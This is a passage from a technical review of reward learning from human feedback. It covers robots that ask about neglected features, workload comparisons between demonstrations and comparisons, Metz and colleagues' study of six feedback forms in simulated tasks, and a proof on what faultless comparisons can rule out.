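ASQ therefore looks at how much each feature varies. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it nearly constant. Suppose a family sets five tables, and the forks are always within a degree of straight, but the glasses stand anywhere from 2 to 12 centimetres from the plates. The robot should ask about the glasses. To decide how much variation is normal, ASQ simulates people who attend to a feature and people who ignore it. A language model first removes features unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple.

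The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from them, it uses a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations. In simulations, the robot learned better from up to five such demonstrations than from demonstrations that focused on randomly chosen features.

### More demonstrations on a real arm

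Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Everyone knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table and away from the laptop and people. Each person taught the robot under three conditions, in which it asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its own attempt first, or named the feature it was unsure about. In each condition, people gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features.

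The researchers measured the change in true reward on a scale where 1 is the range between the worst and best test trajectories. Naming the feature raised the reward by 0.021. The new demonstrations lowered it by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. Naming the feature did significantly better than the other two conditions (p < 0.001), though the gain was only about 2% of the range.

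Most of this gain came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. It used the special β values only when it had named the feature. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the other demonstrations did. When Merker and colleagues applied the special values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But those values are justified only if the robot knows what the person was attending to, and the explanation gave it a reason to assume that this was the named feature. After an explanation, people reported emphasising the named feature in 23 of 24 cases. After watching the robot's attempt, they reported emphasising only other features in nine of 24.

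The explanation was also ambiguous. *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports that some people took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer. Others moved as far away as possible. The two groups' demonstrations shifted the learned reward in opposite directions.

Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload. Scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire averaged 25.6 out of 100 when the robot named the feature, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 when people saw the robot's attempt. People still had to move the same arm the same number of times. Five people preferred having the feature named, five preferred seeing the robot's attempt and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked seeing the attempt said it gave them something concrete to fix.

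### Comparisons with a hint

*Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same three researchers, uses the same method to find neglected features but follows up with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to zero. The researchers call this starting point an informed prior. The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain, which favors pairs that differ in the neglected features because it is uncertain about those. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

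To test these two ideas, the researchers had twelve people answer comparisons under four conditions: with the informed prior, with the explanation, with both, and with neither. In each condition, each person compared ten pairs of simulated trajectories for each of two neglected features, or 80 pairs in total. A program, rather than the participants, supplied the flawed demonstrations. The researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so the study did not test whether the robot could find them.

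The informed prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward function (p < 0.001 for each), by about the same amount when used alone. Together, they improved it more than expected from their separate effects. After an explanation, the robot also assumed that only the named feature had influenced the person's answers. As in the demonstration study, part of the benefit may therefore come from this assumption and not from better answers.

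The explanation also made the questions easier to answer. Average workload fell from 24.7 to 17.6 without the informed prior and from 25.1 to 17.2 with it. But people did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations. One person was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked weighing all the features.

Simulations show why focusing on one feature can become a problem. Suppose the robot asks only about distance to the laptop. The person always prefers the path further away, so the robot becomes increasingly confident that distance matters. But these answers don't show how much extra tilt in the mug the person would accept for another centimetre of distance. When one feature was neglected, the explanation helped most during the first few questions, and then the learned reward function got worse. The researchers suggest widening the person's focus as the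 robot learns, but have not tested when to do so.

### What the two workloads mean for costs

*Asking Smarter Questions* also compares the workload of its explained comparisons with that of the explained demonstrations in the ASQ study. Each group had 12 people.

| NASA-TLX score (0 to 100) | Comparisons | Hand-guided demonstrations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
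| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Physical demand is one of six equally weighted scores, and it accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in overall workload. The study found no evidence that comparisons took more or less mental effort, but with groups of 12, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The two groups also worked in different settings, one with a real robot arm and the other with a screen. Demonstrating from a keyboard, as in the lunar-lander study, would remove most of the physical demand.

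The two studies don't show which form teaches the robot more for the same effort, because they started from different demonstrations and measured improvement in different ways. A demonstration given after an explanation took about 17 seconds, but the comparison study doesn't report how long answers took.

The scores can be used to check INQUIRE's costs, which are twice as high for a demonstration as for a comparison. The ratio of demonstration to comparison scores is 8.3 for physical demand, 1.4 for overall workload, and 1.1 for workload without physical demand. These scores describe a session of 20 comparisons or six demonstrations after some practice, so the ratio for a single answer could be higher. The right costs also depend on who is answering. Some people with paralysis could not guide a robot arm by hand, and Shankar and colleagues found that long series of comparisons exhausted them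 too.

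## Six forms of feedback in ten simulated tasks

Tests of INQUIRE and similar systems used a few dozen questions at most. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Yannick Metz and colleagues, a program gave 10,000 answers in each of six forms for each of ten simulated tasks. In six tasks an agent had to move a body, such as a running cheetah or a walking humanoid. Three tasks involved driving, and one used a robot arm.

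The six forms were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gives a value to a kind of situation, whether or not the robot has just produced it. A family might say that a fork across a plate is bad, or, in a comparison of descriptions, that it is worse than a crooked glass. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents an interface for collecting several forms of feedback from people, defines a description as a qualitative judgement about features.

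### How a program played the person

Metz and colleagues first trained expert programs on each task's true reward and saved copies at many stages of training, so the copies ranged from clumsy to skilled. The researchers recorded the copies' behaviour and cut it into segments of up to 50 steps.

| Form | How the program produced an answer | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scored a segment from 1 to 10 by its true reward | To predict the score from the segment's steps |
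| Comparison | Picked the segment with more reward, leaving out near-ties | To give that segment more reward |
| Demonstration | Let experts continue from a segment's starting point and kept the best attempt | To give the attempt more reward than random behaviour |
| Correction | Paired the same attempt with the original segment | To give the attempt more reward than the original |
| Description | Grouped similar moments and averaged their true rewards | To predict the average |
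| Comparison of descriptions | Picked the group with the higher average | To give that group more reward |

For ratings and descriptions, training reduced the squared difference between the predicted number and the given number. For the other four forms, training used the choice formula, as it does for language models' reward models. A new agent then learned each task from the predicted rewards alone, and the researchers scored its behaviour by the true reward.

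### Why descriptions did best

In three tasks, some forms of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as swimming, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Other forms matched or beat plain comparisons in most tasks. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did best in swimming.

The 10,000 segments have up to 500,000 steps, so each simulated description summarises about 50 moments. It states their average reward exactly, which makes it a reward-value query with a perfect answer. This precision cannot be the whole explanation, because a comparison of two descriptions supplies at most 1 bit, like any other comparison. A more likely reason is that descriptions concern single moments. When a whole segment is rated or compared, the reward model has to infer which of the 50 steps were responsible for the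 result.

People would find such descriptions hard to give. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the official page for that task, lists 17 numbers for the cheetah's state and six for its action. For the humanoid, the state and action numbers in Gymnasium's *Humanoid* total 365. A person would have to assign a value to an average of many such moments, and that average might not be a possible pose. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people is a challenge.

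Performance also fell more for descriptions and ratings than for comparisons when the researchers reduced the number of answers. This test may have been unfair to descriptions and ratings, since the rating scale and the groups of moments still came from the full set. But most people will never answer 10,000 questions, so the results with fewer answers may be closer to ordinary use.

### Errors made by formula

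The researchers then added noise to the feedback. They changed each rating by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, whose width depended on a chosen noise level, and kept the result between 1 and 10. For comparisons and corrections, they added noise to the segments' true rewards and reversed the answer if the order changed. For descriptions, they added noise in proportion to the range of average rewards. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions without rerunning the simulation, so a noisy demonstration was a distorted recording of an expert rather than an attempt by someone less skilled.

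Keeping ratings within the scale also biases them toward the middle. At a noise level of 0.5, one of those tested, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 5 points before the limits apply. A segment with a true rating of 8 then receives 6.1 on average, and one with a true rating of 3 receives 4.9. With noise of about this size, a comparison of the two segments would be right about two times in three.

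As noise increased, the match between the learned and true rewards fell more for reward models trained on ratings and comparisons than for those trained on descriptions. The match for demonstrations started lower and fell less. Noise often harmed the agents' behaviour less than it harmed the reward models, and moderate noise sometimes improved the behaviour. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise mostly reverses close comparisons, which leads the model to rely on clear ones.

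These results don't rank the forms by how well they withstand human error, because the researchers chose the noise and assumed the same level for every form. Ghosal and colleagues found that people's reliability can differ between forms.

### A poor match and good behaviour

Across the tasks, how closely a reward model matched the true reward on recordings kept aside for testing was only weakly related to the performance of the agent trained with it. Reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections matched poorly, yet those trained on demonstrations brought the humanoid almost to expert level. For the four-legged "ant", models that matched closely produced mediocre agents.

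One reason is that very different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose a robot goes from the kitchen through the hall to the table, with a discount of 0.9. The true reward is 0 for reaching the hall and 10 for reaching the table, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A learned reward of 18 for the hall and −10 for the table looks wrong, but the trip is still worth 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the learned reward is also −2 for each step of waiting in the hall, a robot that stays there forever gets 18 − 18 = 0, the same as under the true reward.

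The learned reward in this example comes from adding

0.9 × B(next place) − B(current place)

to the true reward of every step, where B is 20 for the hall and 0 elsewhere. This is called potential shaping. It never changes which behaviour is best, whatever B is, provided that B is zero where the task ends. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of changes that leave the best behaviour the same, which is larger still.

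The humanoid result also has a simpler explanation. In Gymnasium, the true reward is 5 points for every step the humanoid stays up, plus a reward for moving forward, minus small penalties. An attempt lasts up to 1,000 steps, so just staying up earns about 5,000 points, or 86% of the experts' average of 5,818. A reward model that has learned only to distinguish an expert's posture from random flailing could therefore train an agent that scores highly. The same model would match the true reward poorly on recordings of upright humanoids, where most of the variation in reward comes from speed. The cheetah gets no points for staying up, so this shortcut would not work in that task.

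A close match can also fail to train good behaviour. An agent looks for whatever the model rewards most, which may be unlike any of the recordings, and the model's predictions are unreliable there. The model may also give the agent's likely actions rewards that are too similar. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a language model can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if it gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the language model is likely to write. The minimum training time in the theorem scales as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long. The paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this.

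How closely a learned reward matches the true one sometimes predicts how well agents trained on it will perform. In a maze task in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), agents trained on learned rewards close to the true one performed at a near-expert level, even after a wall had moved. Agents trained from scratch on two rewards much further from the true one performed poorly, although the agents that had learned alongside those rewards did reasonably well. A reward function can therefore be adequate for the paths one agent takes but misleading elsewhere.

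The right measure depends on the purpose. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) judges a learned reward by how closely its ranking of trajectories matches the true reward's ranking, partly because training agents takes so much computation. This measure suits someone who wants to check or reuse the reward function, but a developer who needs a working agent still has to train one.

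### Averaging the six models

Metz and colleagues also trained agents on the average prediction of all six reward models, after putting the predictions on a common scale. For the cheetah, these agents did as well as those trained on the best single form of feedback. For a two-legged walker, they did no better than agents trained on a typical single form, and sometimes worse.

Leaving out a poor form of feedback seems to help. In preliminary tests on the cheetah task, every pair of forms that excluded corrections did better than either form alone. Corrections, the weakest form there, worsened the combinations that included them. Each test used only four runs, and the questions were about single steps.

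A second version gave a form of feedback more weight when the parts of its reward model agreed. This can reduce the influence of a form with too little data, but not that of a biased form, because a consistent bias does not make the parts disagree.

### What faultless comparisons can rule out

In theory, comparisons come out ahead of demonstrations and corrections. The proof is in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, published in July 2026 by Ali Larian and colleagues. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features. If Φ(a) lists the feature totals of trajectory a, and w the weights, then a correct answer that a is at least as good as b means

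w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) ≥ 0

Each answer rules out the weights that violate this condition. Let H be the set of weights that remain after every possible answer in one form. The propositions state that

H(comparisons) ⊊ H(demonstrations) and H(comparisons) ⊊ H(corrections)

where ⊊ means that the first set lies inside the second and is smaller. Demonstrations and corrections contrast only trajectories with the same start. Comparisons can express the same contrasts and add others between different starts.

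Suppose a robot can lay an empty table or finish a half-laid one, and can do each task carefully or quickly. One point of speed is worth 1, and one point of neatness is worth an unknown amount w.

| Start | Manner | Neatness | Speed | Reward | Reward if w = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty table | Careful | 5 | 0 | 5w | 9.0 |
| Empty table | Quick | 1 | 4 | w + 4 | 5.8 |
| Half-laid table | Careful | 3 | 1 | 3w + 1 | 6.4 |
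| Half-laid table | Quick | 2 | 3 | 2w + 3 | 6.6 |

If the true value of w is 1.8, the person demonstrates the careful manner on the empty table, which shows that w is above 1. On the half-laid table the person demonstrates the quick manner, which shows that w is below 2. Corrections give the same two limits. But a comparison can offer a choice between the quick job on the empty table and the careful job on the half-laid one. The person prefers the second, which shows that w is above 1.5.

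The propositions assume that answers are unlimited and faultless, and that at least one comparison adds information the other form does not already imply. This second assumption makes the set strictly smaller. For corrections, it requires at least two different starts.

Chance outcomes can reverse the advantage. Skalse and colleagues point out that even faultless comparisons show only the order of trajectories, which may not be enough to choose the best behaviour under uncertainty. For example, a family may rank carrying all the plates in one stack (worth 10) above making two trips (8), and both above dropping the stack. With a one-in-ten chance of a fall, carrying the stack is worth 9 on average if a fall is worth 0, but 6 if a fall is worth −30. The ranking is the same in both cases, but a demonstration by someone who knows the risk would show which choice is better.

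### Why theory and simulation differ

The propositions concern how many reward functions remain possible, whereas Metz and colleagues measured how well agents behaved in the task they had trained on. A test in that task can miss the benefit of a more precise reward. In the example with the tables, every w between 1 and 2 leads to the same behaviour at both tables, so the extra comparison helps only if the robot moves to a home where the right choice depends on whether w is above, say, 1.3. Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited answers from one environment can leave the reward undetermined for another.

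The amount of data also differs. Ten thousand segments form about 50 million pairs, so 10,000 comparisons cover about 0.02% of them. Larian and colleagues drew between one and 20 random answers in a small grid world. Demonstrations ruled out the most possible rewards at every number of answers, and comparisons came close only at 15 to 20.

The simulated demonstrations also differed from those in the proof, because the reward model contrasted them with random behaviour rather than with every other behaviour possible from the same start. The proof doesn't cover descriptions, so their success doesn't conflict with it.

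### Equal numbers, unequal work

Giving 10,000 answers can take far more work in one form than in another. At the speeds White and colleagues measured for short clips of simulated bodies, 10,000 ratings would take about 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons about 19. A 50-step demonstration with the humanoid lasts three-quarters of a second, but the person would have to set 17 joint forces at each step, or 850 in all. In many demonstrations, the body would also start off balance because of a clumsy agent's earlier actions. Nobody could control the humanoid by hand in this way, although people found it easy to fly a lunar lander with four keys.

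Demonstrations and corrections relied on simulated experts, some of which were far from the best possible. Those kept for the two-legged walker scored between 3,717 and 5,860. Ratings, comparisons and descriptions came directly from the true reward. This mismatch puts demonstrations and corrections at a disadvantage unrelated to human error. Metz and colleagues consider it the main limitation of their method.

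Some evidence for ratings comes from people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports a study in which eight raters chose how many levels their scales should have, and used from four to 12. Some put only one trajectory in a level. Even so, agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. The same paper cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves.
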